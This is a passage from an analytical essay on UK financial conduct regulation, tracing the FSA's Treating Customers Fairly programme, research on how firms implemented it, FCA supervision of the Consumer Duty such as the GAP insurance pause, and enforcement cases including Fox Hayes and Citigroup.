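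This is an improvement, because a compliance officer who knows where to look and when the next report is due has less reason to fear missing something. Labelling old letters is less helpful, because they remain online and the label does not show whether the FCA has changed its mind. If a 2019 letter criticised a sales practice, the FCA may well still dislike the practice, so a cautious firm will probably keep a copy of the letter.

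The TCF papers show that guidance can stay in circulation after the rule it explains has been replaced. In December 2025, more than two years after Principle 12 had replaced Principle 6 for business under the Duty, the FCA's website still carried the FSA's 2006 paper and two papers from 2007, on culture and on management information. Some firms had asked about the papers' status. In June 2026 the FCA removed references to TCF from the Handbook and dealt with outdated references to Principles 6 and 7. The FCA (2026) instrument also deleted a pointer to older guidance on how product providers and distributors should treat customers fairly.

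The rulebook has barely shrunk. MoneyAge's *FCA outlines action plan in Consumer Duty rule review* quotes Alison Gay, a consultant, as saying that the FCA planned to remove 100 pages from a rulebook of more than 10,000. According to the FCA's *Consumer Duty requirements review* page, last updated in June 2026, the regulator has decided for now against broader reviews of its rules on product governance, client assets, and training and competence.

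Some of the cuts make firms rely more on judgement. Sellers of funeral plans, for example, had to review their products at least every 12 months. The FCA removed that minimum in June 2026, and firms must now choose and record a suitable interval. Most respondents supported the change because the plans last for many years. A minority thought the market, which the FCA had regulated only since 2022, was too immature for firms to set their own timetable, and a few firms expected no material savings. Compliance with the old rule was easy to check, but firms may now want to know what counts as a suitable interval, and the FCA would have to answer with guidance.

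Smaller firms have been asking for more guidance during the pruning. They told the FCA that they struggled to find the requirements that applied to them, and wanted plainer language and more examples, especially for the less detailed rules. Many felt they were paying outside experts unnecessarily. The FCA chose to produce a short directory of the relevant rules and guidance, combined with examples, rather than long guides to single issues. It published a pilot on 20 May 2026, aimed first at credit brokers. There are about 15,000 of them, and the FCA estimates that fewer than 4% are large. Insurance intermediaries, financial advisers and mortgage intermediaries have since expressed interest in a similar guide. The FCA also has separate plans for examples about AI.

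The pilot concentrates on good practice. The FCA's *Handbook Notice No 142* (2026) explains that examples of good practice make it easier to show what is proportionate for a small firm. But they do not show the minimum a firm must do to comply. Without examples of poor practice to mark that minimum, a nervous broker may copy the good examples more closely than the Duty requires.

Simplifying rules can also produce new guidance, as happened when the FCA changed its rules on clients' money. Firms must keep their own money separate from their clients', but banks sometimes pay interest that belongs to the firm into a client account. The FCA proposed to allow this if the firm had asked the bank to pay the interest elsewhere and removed the interest within one business day. Respondents wanted to know how often a firm had to ask and what evidence it should keep. The FCA redrafted the rule and added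 guidance that one request per account is enough, that a single request can cover several accounts, and that an email will do.

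## Supervision and what firms did in response

When the FSA first announced its Treating Customers Fairly programme in June 2001, it planned to write new rules and use its formal powers. By the relaunch in July 2004, it had decided that firms should work out for themselves what Principle 6 required. The regulation scholar Sharon Gilad recounts in *Enlisting Commitment to Internal Compliance via Reframing and Delegation* (2010) that repeated mis-selling scandals had made the FSA doubt that more rules would help.

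Under the new approach, senior managers had to find and fix whatever might lead to unfair treatment, then measure whether the changes had worked. The FSA's supervisors would judge how well the firm had examined itself.

Early reports were encouraging, but they came mostly from the firms. In a pilot study, senior managers at six of the largest retail groups told the FSA that they were committed to fair treatment, according to a trade-press report, MPA's *FSA publishes progress report on fair treatment of customers*. In July 2006, 80% of major retail firms and 50% of medium-sized ones believed they were at least "implementing" TCF. The FSA had found, however, that senior managers' commitment often did not reach the staff who dealt with customers. It gave the slower firms until the end of March 2007 to be implementing TCF in a substantial part of their business.

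### Two tests with opposite results

In May 2007 the FSA announced that 93% of major retail firms had met the March deadline, as had 87% of medium-sized firms, 74% of the wholesale firms to which TCF was relevant, and 41% of small firms. A year later, the FSA assessed 96 firms against a new deadline, and only 13% passed.

The main difference from 2007 was in what the FSA tested. Small firms do not explain the reversal, because none were among the 96 firms assessed, and large and medium-sized firms had done best in 2007. The FSA had chosen most of the large retail groups and a sample of other "relationship-managed" firms, meaning firms with their own FSA supervisor.

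| | March 2007 | March 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Be implementing TCF in a substantial part of the business | Have measures that can test whether customers get fair treatment |
| What a firm had to show | Resources, responsibilities, plans, processes and the "capability" to deliver TCF | Measures that capture the right outcome, are accurate and are ready for managers to use |
| Firms assessed | Major retail groups, 436 medium-sized firms, 66 wholesale firms and 659 small firms | 96 relationship-managed firms |
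| Share that passed | 93%, 87%, 74% and 41% respectively | 13% |

A bank could pass the 2007 test before customers noticed any difference, because it needed only people in charge, a plan and some means of carrying it out. The sample sizes reported in Compliance Monitor's *TCF* are respectable, but the small firms' result came from a telephone survey in December 2006 and January 2007. According to Professional Adviser's *FSA to intensify focus on failing TCF firms*, the FSA admitted that some of those firms may have improved before the deadline. Small firms also had more trouble understanding the task. The FSA Smaller Businesses Practitioner Panel (2007) wanted the regulator to explain "exactly what it is they need to do".

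In November 2007 the FSA reported that senior managers were taking TCF seriously, but that there was little evidence of better results for customers. It called for "renewed energy and drive", according to Insurance Times' *Report calls for renewed energy to deliver better results*.

The 2008 test was much more intrusive. Most firms first completed a questionnaire about how they measured fair treatment. Supervisors then read the reports that senior managers used and interviewed the staff who produced them. At large groups, they read the highest-level reports for the whole business and then examined an area where they thought customers were most at risk. They often listened to customers' calls or read a few files to check for problems that didn't show up in the firm's figures. Other FSA staff reviewed every assessment for consistency.

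Many firms collected plenty of figures that measured the wrong things. Some measured how quickly they answered complaints, which does not show whether the answers were fair. Others counted their annual product reviews without explaining what the reviews had found. Many relied on customer satisfaction surveys, with questions such as "was the branch clean when you walked in?" Asking customers whether the firm had explained all the risks was not much better, because a customer who never heard about a risk cannot know it was left out.

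The FSA found that firms failed to make the necessary progress on Treating Customers Fairly when they left it to a project manager or the compliance department. It found that firms did best when they spelled out how fair treatment would affect staff bonuses. These are the FSA's own observations about a small group of successful firms, so they are suggestive at most.

Even this test did not measure fairness. Sarah Wilson, the FSA director in charge of TCF, said the results showed that firms lacked adequate information, which "does not mean that they are treating their customers unfairly", according to Out-Law's *Firms must intensify efforts on Treating Customers Fairly, warns FSA*. Minutes that Gilad obtained from a July 2008 industry discussion forum show that its members thought the 87% of firms that failed might be fair but unable to prove it, while the 13% that passed might be unfair but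 have the data to prove otherwise. The forum had an interest in playing down the failures, but it was right that a firm could pass in March 2008 while treating customers badly, provided that its measures could detect this.

### The missing results for December 2008

The last deadline mattered most because it required firms to show, by the end of December 2008, that they were consistently treating customers fairly. Good measures would no longer be enough without good results. The FSA thought that about 80% of the 96 firms could still meet the deadline with "a very substantial, continuing effort".

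According to Gilad (2012), in *How Firms Translate Regulatory Messages*, supervisors gave each failing firm a risk mitigation plan, the FSA's term for a list of things to put right by December. They mostly set expectations and deadlines for firms whose managers they trusted, and went further with the others. By June 2008 the FSA had asked to meet several boards, demanded more information from two firms and sent specialist teams back to three. It had also required one firm to commission a report from a "skilled person", an outside expert such as an auditor or consultant, and referred one firm for enforcement.

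The FSA planned to assess a sample of firms in the first half of 2009 and publish the results that September. It would then close the TCF programme and make fair treatment part of ordinary supervision. But on 12 November 2008, it brought forward the move to ordinary supervision and dropped the report (FSA, 2008). The December deadline still applied. Jon Pain, the FSA's managing director for retail markets, said the change would deliver the programme's benefits "more quickly". Gilad says the FSA made the change because it needed its supervisors for the financial crisis. The two explanations are compatible, but the crisis seems the more likely motive, since publishing a report would not have delayed any benefits.

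As a result, there is no published pass rate for the one deadline that concerned how firms treated customers. The firms in Gilad's sample that were inspected after December 2008 all reported that the FSA accepted they had "embedded" TCF. Many firms in the sample had failed in March. They may have improved quickly, or the FSA may have become easier to satisfy once it had more urgent problems. Gilad warns against reading the passes as proof of fairness.

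### How firms interpreted fairness

Gilad's 2012 study is the most detailed account of what happened inside firms. She counted how often certain themes appeared in 16 speeches that FSA officials gave between 2003 and 2008. She also held 50 interviews with 61 people between February 2008 and July 2010. Most worked for large banks, building societies and insurers, and the rest were mainly consultants and trade association officials. She had enough detail on 16 firms to classify the changes they made.

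In their speeches, FSA officials mentioned senior or top management 165 times and culture 97 times, but mis-selling only 17 times. Gilad thinks they were probably avoiding a subject that firms found contentious. This was tactful, but it meant a manager could hear several speeches about TCF without having to consider whether the firm was mis-selling anything.

For the first three years most firms did very little, because they believed they were already fair. Among the firms on which Gilad had enough information, only two had started a formal change programme by 2005. Four more started one in 2006, and fifteen in 2007 or 2008. Managers pointed to high satisfaction scores and loyal customers. One compliance officer said the chief executive had been offended by the idea that a company could grow from a back room into a major listed business without knowing how to treat customers. Interviewees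 often described mis-selling as something from the 1980s and 1990s, or as a problem at other firms. Some blamed poor paperwork or the media.

Even the early starters had other motives. Five of the six were medium-sized insurers that thought they had fallen behind competitors in marketing and saw TCF as a chance to catch up.

Pressure from the FSA eventually changed firms' behaviour, though they still considered themselves fair. By Gilad's count, Principle 6 featured in none of the FSA's fines against firms in 2002, 20% in 2005 and 67% in 2007. Some chief executives received personal letters saying that the FSA was dissatisfied with their progress. Compliance officers then found an argument their colleagues could accept, which was that if the firm was already fair, it only had to prove it.

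All 16 firms built a management information system for TCF, typically a spreadsheet organised around the FSA's six outcomes, with targets and a red, amber or green rating for each measure. Most of the data already existed, and firms tended to set targets close to their current performance. All 16 also trained their staff, often with a computer-based test, and put TCF slogans on posters, mugs and screen savers. One compliance officer who saw new posters all over a subsidiary asked whether the FSA had visited.

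Firms also merged TCF with "customer experience" work, a branch of marketing that uses feedback to make customers happier and more loyal. This influenced what they changed. Nine firms adjusted staff bonuses, often by adding a measure of satisfaction or loyalty, but none changed the commission it paid to outside distributors. Eleven changed how they designed or reviewed products, mainly by consulting customers more, but very few simplified complicated products.

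FSA officials had warned that satisfied customers might have had a very unfair deal. Some interviewees took this warning seriously, but others thought fairness was largely about managing customers' feelings. One said that 80% of customers whose insurance claims the firm had rejected still felt fairly treated, because staff had explained the decision clearly and sympathetically. A good explanation is worth having, but customers could feel just as fairly treated if the firm had rejected their claims wrongly.

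Meanwhile, many of the firms that Gilad interviewed were selling single-premium payment protection insurance (PPI). Customers paid for the whole policy at the start of a loan and got almost nothing back if they repaid the loan early. Mis-selling continued while firms built their spreadsheets and trained their staff, and it later led to compensation on an enormous scale. The FSA knew that PPI was a problem. Its June 2008 report describes a firm whose senior managers received too little information to spot unsuitable PPI sales.

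The PPI case shows that a firm can have a dashboard, trained staff and a senior manager in charge of fairness and still mis-sell a profitable product. An alignment duty would have the same weakness if the regulator accepted policies and training records as evidence of how an AI system behaves. The case does not show that TCF achieved nothing, since nobody knows how firms would have behaved without it.

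Gilad's study has several limits. She studied only large firms, and six firms and the FSA refused to take part. Most of her interviewees inside firms ran TCF programmes, so they had reason to speak well of them. She asked an open question about the main changes, so a firm may have made changes nobody mentioned, and she calls her counts a "rough approximation". Small differences between the counts therefore mean little, but a finding that applies to all 16 firms is harder to dismiss. The sample also covered much of the relevant market, including 70% of the 30 financial groups that generated the most complaints to the ombudsman in 2009.

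### Three of Black's paradoxes

When Black described the paradoxes of principles-based regulation in 2008, she noted that no one had yet researched in detail how firms were implementing TCF. Three of her paradoxes concern behaviour inside firms and can be tested, at least roughly, against Gilad's interviews.

The compliance paradox is that firms given more freedom may all become cautious in the same way. Black took the idea from Schwarcz's *The 'Principles' Paradox* (2008), which argues that people who face unpredictable liability will choose the most conservative interpretation of a principle unless the law protects judgements made in good faith. Black added that consultants spread the same methods between firms, and mentioned anecdotal evidence of an "arms race" to buy the latest and most expensive compliance models.

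Gilad's findings support the part about uniformity. The 16 firms produced very similar spreadsheets, although the FSA had not prescribed the format and had been discouraging firms from relying too much on numbers. She thinks the firms chose this format because they already used scorecards like these to manage risk and performance.

The findings do not support Schwarcz's argument about caution. A cautious firm would have assumed that fairness required a lot and stopped its most doubtful sales, but most firms assumed that it required little and collected evidence to support what they already did. Weak enforcement may explain why. Schwarcz's argument depends on people fearing liability, and until 2006 the FSA seldom cited Principle 6 when it fined a firm. Firms were mainly reluctant to spend money, and some waited for the FSA to explain what it wanted.

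The internal-management paradox is that principles give compliance departments a bigger role, but only strong departments can take advantage of it, and weak ones may be overwhelmed. Black cites a PwC survey in which 30% of financial institutions said their boards' incomplete acceptance or understanding of compliance was a significant hurdle. Compliance staff used to checking boxes would also have to make difficult judgements.

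In 14 of the 16 firms Gilad studied, managers outside compliance took over the coordination of TCF. Of the two exceptions, one never thought it needed a change programme, and in the other the compliance officer was trying to hand the job over. This fits Black's prediction that compliance departments would struggle, but the interviews suggest that they lacked authority more than skill. Colleagues treated anything from compliance as paperwork for the regulator, so compliance officers often wanted business managers to take charge.

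Under the new arrangement, coordinators often let each business unit choose its measures and propose its targets. A manager at one bank imagined a unit suggesting that it would be fine if 30% of its investment advice was suitable, and the coordinators replying that the FSA generally expected 90%. Gilad notes that a board could find it harder to tell how the whole firm was doing when many units chose their own measures.

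The ethical paradox is the hardest to test. Principles should encourage managers to consider what is right. But managers can't be sure what the regulator will accept, so they may come to treat a breach as one more business risk, weighing how likely the firm is to get caught and what that would cost. Black also worries that risk management turns ethics into a set of procedures. She thinks detailed rules do not avoid either problem.

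Gilad found plenty of procedure but much less sign of managers calculating whether they could get away with something. A related article, *Institutionalizing fairness in financial markets* (Gilad, 2011), argues that researchers pay too much attention to profit and too little to emotion, because managers resist a duty that threatens their idea of what kind of firm they work for. The offended chief executive fits this argument. However, few people would tell a researcher that they had weighed up the cost of a breach, and PPI was lucrative enough to make the calculation tempting. The interviews therefore support Black's worry about procedures but don't settle whether managers made such calculations.

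If Gilad is right about emotion, a regulator may have trouble with sincere firms as well as cynical ones, because a manager who believes the firm is fair will not look for evidence that it isn't.

### How the FCA supervises the Consumer Duty

The FCA has several ways to check compliance with the Consumer Duty, but much of the work falls to firms, which must monitor their customers' outcomes and act on what they find. An insurer might compare how often different groups of customers make successful claims, then investigate why one group does worse. The results go into the annual report to the board, and a board that approves a weak report cannot easily argue later that only the compliance department was responsible for fairness.

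Supervisors can then test the firm's account. In a multi-firm review, they ask a group of firms the same questions and compare the answers, which makes unusual prices or complaints easier to notice. If they doubt a firm's evidence or need specialist knowledge, they can require a skilled person's report under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, as the FSA did after the March 2008 test. The skilled person is independent of the firm's managers, but the report takes time and the firm normally pays for it.

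A firm may also agree to restrict its business while it fixes a problem, for example by taking no new customers or withdrawing a product. This gives customers some protection before an investigation has established a breach. Firms sometimes agree under pressure, because the FCA can impose restrictions on those that refuse.

These tools would not by themselves prevent a repeat of TCF's failures. A board could still approve an annual report full of green ratings, much as boards did in 2008. The ban on relying on customers' views of value does rule out one of the mistakes firms made under TCF.

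### The pause in GAP insurance sales

Guaranteed asset protection (GAP) insurance is for people who buy a car on credit. Suppose a driver owes £15,000 on a car that is worth £12,000 when it is wrecked. The ordinary motor insurer pays £12,000, and GAP insurance can cover the other £3,000. The risk of such a shortfall is real, so the FCA could not simply say that the product was useless.

The problem with GAP insurance was its price. FCA data published in November 2022 showed that insurers paid out in claims 5.2% of premiums when customers bought it as an add-on to another product and 7.8% when they bought it separately, among the lowest proportions of any product. In February 2023 the FCA wrote to chief executives about the upcoming Consumer Duty. It expected proper assessments of fair value to lead to "real change", including lower commission on some products and the withdrawal of others.

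In September 2023, two months after the Duty took effect, the FCA asked GAP insurers for figures on premiums, claims and commission; their existing assessments of fair value; and their proposals for improving the product (FCA, *Information on GAP policies*, 2024). The FCA was not satisfied with the replies, according to CNBC Africa's *Insurers pause some car policy sales after UK watchdog intervenes again*.

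In February 2024 the FCA announced that insurers with 80% of the GAP market had agreed to pause sales. It then began talks with the remaining firms, which agreed not to take on new distributors in the meantime. A firm that had paused could resume sales once it showed that its product offered fair value.

The FCA's figures for 2022 show why it was concerned. More than 2.4 million GAP policies were in force, and insurers paid out only 6% of premiums in claims. The FCA reported in May 2024 that some firms paid as much as 70% of premiums in commission to those who sold the policies. The 6% is a market-wide average and the 70% comes from the most extreme firms, so the two figures may not describe the same policy.

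Insurers could defend such low payouts by pointing to their costs, including fair payment for a salesperson who explains a policy properly. Those costs could justify paying out well under 100% of premiums, but they could hardly justify paying out only 6%. The rarity of claims is a weaker defence, because if few cars are wrecked at the wrong moment, premiums should be low. Bad luck is also an implausible explanation for such a low average across so many policies.

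The first sales of GAP insurance resumed in May 2024. The FCA had allowed four firms to return, with "materially lower levels of commission", according to *Bridging the gap*, a note by the law firm Linklaters. The FCA expects changes to GAP insurance to save customers around £70 million (*Information on GAP Insurance*, 2024), or about £29 for each policy in force in 2022. This forecast deserves some caution because the regulator is predicting its own success.

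The case made "fair value" more specific without any change to the rules. Insurers learned that the FCA would compare claims with premiums, and that it would count high commission against a product even if a car dealer received it. They also learned that arguing a product was useful would not justify a bad price. But the rules still set no minimum payout or maximum commission. A firm outside the discussions could work out that a 6% payout was too low, but not whether 20% would have been enough.

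A technical standard could have provided that number. If it had required insurers to pay out at least 40% of premiums, for example, anyone with the data could have identified the failing products in November 2022. Under supervision, insurers went on selling the policies for another 15 months before the pause. But some cheap policies might have failed the standard only because their fixed costs were large relative to the premium, and an insurer might have raised its payout by covering trivial losses. The figures for GAP insurance were so bad, though, that few cases would have been unclear, and a crude minimum would probably have worked well.

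It is also unclear how much the Consumer Duty contributed. Linklaters think it gave the FCA "leverage", and the FCA based its requests on the Duty's rules about price and value. But general insurers also have separate value rules, and the FCA already had the claims data before the Duty took effect. The regulator might have achieved the same result without Principle 12, though perhaps more slowly.

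### Whether firms' evidence has improved

The Duty has made value assessments compulsory, so firms can no longer argue for years about whether they need evidence of fair value. But that evidence may still be poor. Insurers with most of the GAP market could not satisfy the FCA that their products were fair value, even though the FCA's data had pointed to a problem ten months before it asked. Similarly, in March 2008 most firms had reports to show the supervisors, but few had any that answered the question. The comparison is rough, since the FSA assessed a broad group of firms in 2008, while the FCA chose GAP insurance because it already looked bad. Firms selling better products may well have better assessments.

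The regulator's own evidence improved more clearly. In 2008 supervisors had to start with the measures each firm had chosen, and could check them against only a few calls and files. With GAP insurance, the FCA had comparable figures for the whole market, so a firm could not hide a low payout behind a high satisfaction score. The FCA did not have to wait for managers to conclude that their own product was unfair, which Gilad's interviews suggest could have taken a long time.

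This approach works best when a simple figure comes close to measuring what customers care about. The share of premiums paid out in claims does that fairly well for insurance. Such a figure is harder to find for the quality of financial advice, where a supervisor may need to read the customer's file and know something about their life.

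## Enforcement cases against firms

Supervisors can stop a firm from selling a bad product, but punishing the firm for past sales requires enforcement, which begins with a formal investigation and can end in a published penalty. The FCA uses enforcement sparingly. It intervened 382 times in the last financial year, using measures that range from a conversation to formal requirements, according to its newsletter *Enforcement Watch 2* (2026). In the same year it issued 30 final notices, which record the outcomes of cases, and imposed fines of more than £129 million, according to the website of the trade body NPA.

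### From investigation to final notice

Investigators usually get cases from supervisors who suspect serious misconduct. Before opening an investigation, the FCA considers how much harm the conduct caused or could cause, whether the subject is one of its priorities, and whether some other response would work better. It also wants cases that will deter other firms.

If the investigation supports a penalty, the FCA sends a warning notice, considers the firm's reply and then issues a decision notice with its findings. The firm can accept the decision and receive a final notice, or take the case to the Upper Tribunal, which is independent of the FCA and hears the evidence for itself.

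The same process applies to individuals. In September 2026 the FCA (2026) announced its decision to ban Daniel Thomas, a financial adviser, and fine him £742,700 for pension advice he was not qualified to give. He referred the case to the tribunal, so the FCA's findings are provisional and it will take no action until the tribunal rules. Part of the fine would take back, with interest, the fees of about £173,000 that the FCA believes he earned. The fine also includes a percentage of his relevant income, to reflect how serious the misconduct was.

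Most firms settle, and those that settle early pay a smaller penalty. The FCA may also treat a firm more leniently if it has been helpful. It credited one firm, Sapia, with "exemplary cooperation", and an article on Mondaq concludes that early admissions and prompt disclosure were probably the main reason for Sapia's favourable treatment. Early settlement saves time and may get money back to customers sooner, but the smaller penalty also gives a firm with a reasonable argument about the meaning of "fairly" a financial reason to drop it.

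Contesting a case can reduce the fine. In July 2026 the Upper Tribunal cut the fine on Heather Dunne, a pension transfer specialist, from £399,817 to £41,230, and the fine on Richard Fenech, the principal of her firm, from £270,646 to £16,046. According to *Second Time Lucky* (2026), a note on the case by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the tribunal took back less of Dunne's income because it had found only 18% of her advice unsuitable. It also refused to add interest, because the FCA had not explained its delays. The tribunal upheld the bans on both of them. It has less power over bans than over fines, because it can send a ban back to the FCA to reconsider but cannot substitute its own view of whether someone is fit to work in finance.

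### The objection about fair notice

A firm accused of breaching a principle, with no detailed rule to consult, may object that nobody had told it its conduct was wrong. This objection is strongest when the regulator has tolerated a practice for years, because firms may reasonably have taken the regulator's silence as approval.

Black gives the example of the personal pensions scandal. Firms had mis-sold pensions for years without regulatory action before the Securities and Investments Board ordered them to review their past sales. The Board relied on broad requirements to know the customer and give suitable advice. Critics accused it of acting retrospectively, but it had enough determination and political backing to go ahead.

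The FSA accepted that a firm must be able to predict, when it acts, whether it would breach a principle, but it rejected concerns that it was likely to judge firms with hindsight. "We do not believe such concerns are justified," it wrote in its paper on principles-based regulation, according to Insurance Regulation & Accounting's *FSA explains principles-based regulation*.

The FCA kept this position. In its enforcement guide, as it stood in April 2025, the FCA states that it will not take action unless it was possible to determine at the time that the conduct fell short, and that it judges conduct by the standards the principles required at that time. But it denies that "reasonable predictability" is a legal test for whether a firm has broken a rule. The FCA has therefore promised restraint without giving firms a defence. It also makes the first judgement about what was predictable after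 it has seen the harm, which usually looks more predictable by then.

The FSA relied on two principles and no detailed rule in its case against Citigroup, but the conduct made the case a fairly easy one. Five traders in London used a program to place orders for a German government bond on several European markets at once. They sold €12.9 billion of government bonds within seconds, then bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. The orders were for more bonds than existed, and at least one market had to close. The FSA fined Citigroup £4 million and took back its profit of £9.96 million because the bank had failed to use due care and to control its business properly.

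No rule prohibited the strategy because nobody had imagined it. Even without a warning, though, a bank should expect trouble if it disrupts several markets for days. Other banks could learn to examine how a new trading program would affect a market before using it, even if the rulebook does not mention it.

BlueCrest, a hedge fund manager, disputed a penalty of £40,806,700 under Principle 8, which deals with conflicts of interest. According to a judgment published by the National Archives, the FCA argued that because the firm failed to manage a conflict, investors in its external fund got a worse service than their fees entitled them to expect. The case suggests to fund managers that the FCA may judge a conflict partly by what customers got for their money. The link between a conflict and poor value is less obvious than the link between a disrupted market and a careless bank, so the objection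 about fair notice is stronger here.

Neither case was decided on the fairness duty in Principle 6. The Financial Services and Markets Tribunal did consider fair treatment in 2007, in *Neil Haworth v The Financial Services Authority*, and agreed with the FSA that an individual had failed to treat a customer fairly. But Haworth did not appear and had no lawyer, so nobody argued for a narrower view of fairness. By then the FSA was citing Principle 6 in most of its fines against firms, as Gilad's count showed, but a firm that settles such a case does not argue for a narrower view either.

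### What the tribunal demanded in Fox Hayes

Black saw signs in *Fox Hayes v The Financial Services Authority* (2007) that the Financial Services and Markets Tribunal might require more precision from the FSA. Fox Hayes was a firm of solicitors in Leeds with permission to approve financial promotions. In 2003 and 2004 it approved letters in which unauthorised overseas companies offered British investors a free research report on shares they already owned. Investors who asked for the report could also agree to further contact. The companies then telephoned them to sell high-risk shares quoted in the United States. About 670 people bought shares, almost all of which eventually lost most of their value.

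The FSA decided in September 2006 to fine the firm £150,000. It relied on two rules that were nearly as vague as principles. One required the firm to take reasonable steps to ensure that a promotion was "clear, fair and not misleading", and the other prohibited it from approving a promotion if it had reason to doubt that the overseas company would be honest and reliable. At the tribunal the FSA added a charge under Principle 2, which requires due skill, care and diligence. The tribunal could consider this charge even though the decision notice had not mentioned it, so a firm that appeals may face more charges than it started with.

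Malcolm Jones, the partner who checked the promotions, had asked the FSA for help several times. He telephoned in January 2003 to explain the checks he planned, and an official told him he would be doing "more than most". That September he wrote to ask whether there was any reason not to act for his overseas clients. The FSA replied that this was a commercial decision for the firm. The FSA had also issued press releases warning about overseas companies, while adding that not all of them were unreliable. When Jones asked which ones were unreliable, the FSA did not tell him.

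The tribunal thought the FSA should have been clearer, and that if the FSA could not give a warning in clear and fair language, it could not later treat what it had said as a warning. The tribunal also criticised gaps in the firm's checks, such as its failure to write to the referees named by one client. But the FSA had issued no guidance on what checks to make, and on balance the tribunal found no breach of Principle 2. It found only that by mid-November 2003, complaints from investors, enquiries from the press and a notice from the Spanish regulator should have made the firm doubt its clients. It proposed to cut the fine to £70,000, partly because the FSA had not given the firm the help it could have.

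Gray (2008), in *EU legal commentary*, wrote that the tribunal's reasoning would give "some comfort" to firms uncertain how to comply with Principle 2.

Fox Hayes's senior partner, Robert Manning, had secretly received commissions from the business and disclosed them to the tribunal only at the end of the hearing. In February 2008 the tribunal decided that commissions of £814,039 counted as the firm's profits and set the penalty at £146,000, according to the case summary *Fox Hayes v Financial Services Authority*. The FSA appealed, and in February 2009 the Court of Appeal ruled in its favour.

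Estates Gazette's *Financial Services Authority v Fox Hayes LLP* summarises the court's reasoning, which was much less sympathetic to the firm. The court found that the letters hid their purpose of getting investors on the telephone to sell them risky shares. Fox Hayes knew this, so it had not taken reasonable steps to make the promotions clear and fair. It also had every reason to doubt its clients' honesty, especially once the court treated everything the senior partner knew as known to the firm. The court raised the penalty to £954,770. InsureReinsure reports that this included £454,770 in respect of the commissions.

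The court also rejected the criticism of the FSA. Firms must comply with the rules, but a regulator has no duty to advise them whether particular conduct would comply, and nobody can legitimately criticise it for declining. Wrong advice from the regulator may affect the penalty, but only if the firm had disclosed all the facts. The FSA had not known all the facts about Fox Hayes, so any reassurance it gave was worthless.

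A firm can therefore ask the regulator a sincere question, get no useful answer, and still be punished for guessing wrong. This is harsh, but firms know more about their own business than an official on the telephone does, and if silence were a defence, they could protect themselves by asking about everything. Fox Hayes is a poor test of how the courts would treat an innocent mistake, because the firm knew what the letters were for and its senior partner was taking secret payments. A firm that had acted honestly might at least get a smaller fine.

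### The Consumer Duty's first investigations

The FCA opened its first investigation under the Consumer Duty in August 2024, 13 months after the Duty took effect. It had six open in January 2026 and 11 by July. The July newsletter mentions no completed case, and the FCA does not appear to have imposed any penalty based on Principle 12 by November 2026.

| Sector | Investigations | What the FCA is examining |
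|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 6 | Claims handling and value in home and travel insurance (3 firms); failures that kept customers from their account information and delayed complaints (2); a travel policy with reduced features (1) |
| Claims management | 2 | Pressure to sign up and claims about cost at one firm; sign-ups without consent, with allegations of forged signatures, at the other |
| Wealth management | 1 | High fees, promotions and the treatment of vulnerable customers |
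| Peer-to-peer lending | 1 | Misleading or unclear information, and possible conflicts of interest over some loans |
| Financial advice | 1 | Missing or undocumented assessments of fair value |

Some of these cases would test the Duty much more than others. Forging a customer's signature is clearly wrong even without Principle 12. The small advice firm's case may also be simple, because a missing value assessment is itself a breach. But the wealth manager's case could require the FCA to explain when a fee is too high for the service. The travel insurance case, which concerns removing features from a policy (the FCA calls this "hollowing out"), could show how much an insurer can remove before the product stops meeting customers' needs.

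One explanation for the lack of penalties is that the Duty does not cover conduct before July 2023. The FCA also gave firms time to adapt, and says it never expected to use its enforcement powers immediately. At one of the claims management firms, the conduct under investigation took place between April and December 2025, so the FCA could not have finished that case much earlier.

Enforcement is also slow. The FSA began investigating Fox Hayes in April 2004 and issued its decision notice 29 months later. At that pace, the FCA would reach a decision in its first Consumer Duty case in January 2027. Appeals add more time. *Fox Hayes v FSA penalty* records that the dispute over the penalty was back before a tribunal in 2010 because the business had passed through a sequence of partnerships with different members. One old case is a rough guide at best, but it shows that three years without a penalty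 need not mean the regulator is reluctant to impose one.

The other explanation is that the FCA prefers supervision to enforcement. It says it may not need a formal investigation if an intervention has dealt with the harm. It has commissioned around 30 skilled person reviews that refer to the Duty, and has persuaded several firms to restrict their business. One of these firms, a fund manager that could not show it was delivering fair value, agreed to take no new investors and to stop charging fees to its funds, and is now in liquidation.

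Delay is probably the main reason there have been no penalties so far. If the FCA preferred supervision to enforcement, it would have had little reason to open five more investigations in six months. It has also investigated firms after supervisors had stopped the harm, including both claims management firms, to find out whether the firms had broken the rules before then. But an investigation can end without a penalty, so delay will become a less convincing explanation if there are still no penalties in two or three years.

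### How much firms can learn from cases

A final notice does not bind the FCA or the tribunal as a precedent binds a court. If the case was settled, nobody independent has tested the reasoning, and the notice is evidence of what the FCA thinks and what one firm would accept in return for a smaller fine.

Enforcement notices have some value as evidence of what the FCA thinks, which is mostly what firms want to know. A good notice describes what a firm did in enough detail for competitors to compare it with their own practice. But notices describe unacceptable conduct, usually serious cases of it, so a firm can learn little from them about how much better it has to be. The FCA also chooses which cases to bring, and may choose ones it can easily win. A series of notices about terrible sales calls would do little to clarify what "fair value" means.

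Higher court judgments are binding, but there are few of them, partly because settlement discounts encourage firms to settle. Fox Hayes was the first appeal from the financial services tribunal to reach the Court of Appeal, according to the barristers' chambers Fountain Court.

The FCA now tries to help firms learn from its enforcement cases before the cases finish. Lawyers at Linklaters consider news about the conduct the FCA is questioning "especially valuable" because the Duty is new and leaves firms considerable discretion. The July newsletter also interprets some of the rules, stating, for example, that a firm cannot be acting in good faith if it knowingly makes or distributes poor-value products. A firm that ignores its own figures showing poor value may therefore face charges under both the value rule and the good-faith rule.

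Unfinished cases give firms little guidance, however. The FCA has named only the two claims management firms, and its descriptions of the others are short. A wealth manager reading about "high fees" does not learn how high they were, and the FCA may decide that the firm it described did nothing wrong. Mondaq's *A Consumer Duty Focus On Supervision And Enforcement* concludes more broadly that the FCA now assumes firms have procedures for the Duty and wants evidence that these improve decisions and outcomes. That is useful to a board, but the FCA could have explained it in a speech without opening any cases.

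For now, firms get more detail from published examples than from enforcement. On 29 October 2026 the FCA published findings on value in consumer finance, which Legal 500's *Consumer Duty Under The Spotlight* (2026) summarises. They include two faults that a lender can check for without waiting for an FCA fine. Some lenders had justified their prices by their own costs without properly assessing what customers got in return, and others disclosed material fees late in the application process.

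### Enforcement and political support

Black's enforcement paradox is that principles need enforcement to be credible, but too much enforcement drives firms back to detailed rules. Principles also give regulators flexible powers, which they may use too cautiously if politicians, the media or their own senior managers do not support tough action.

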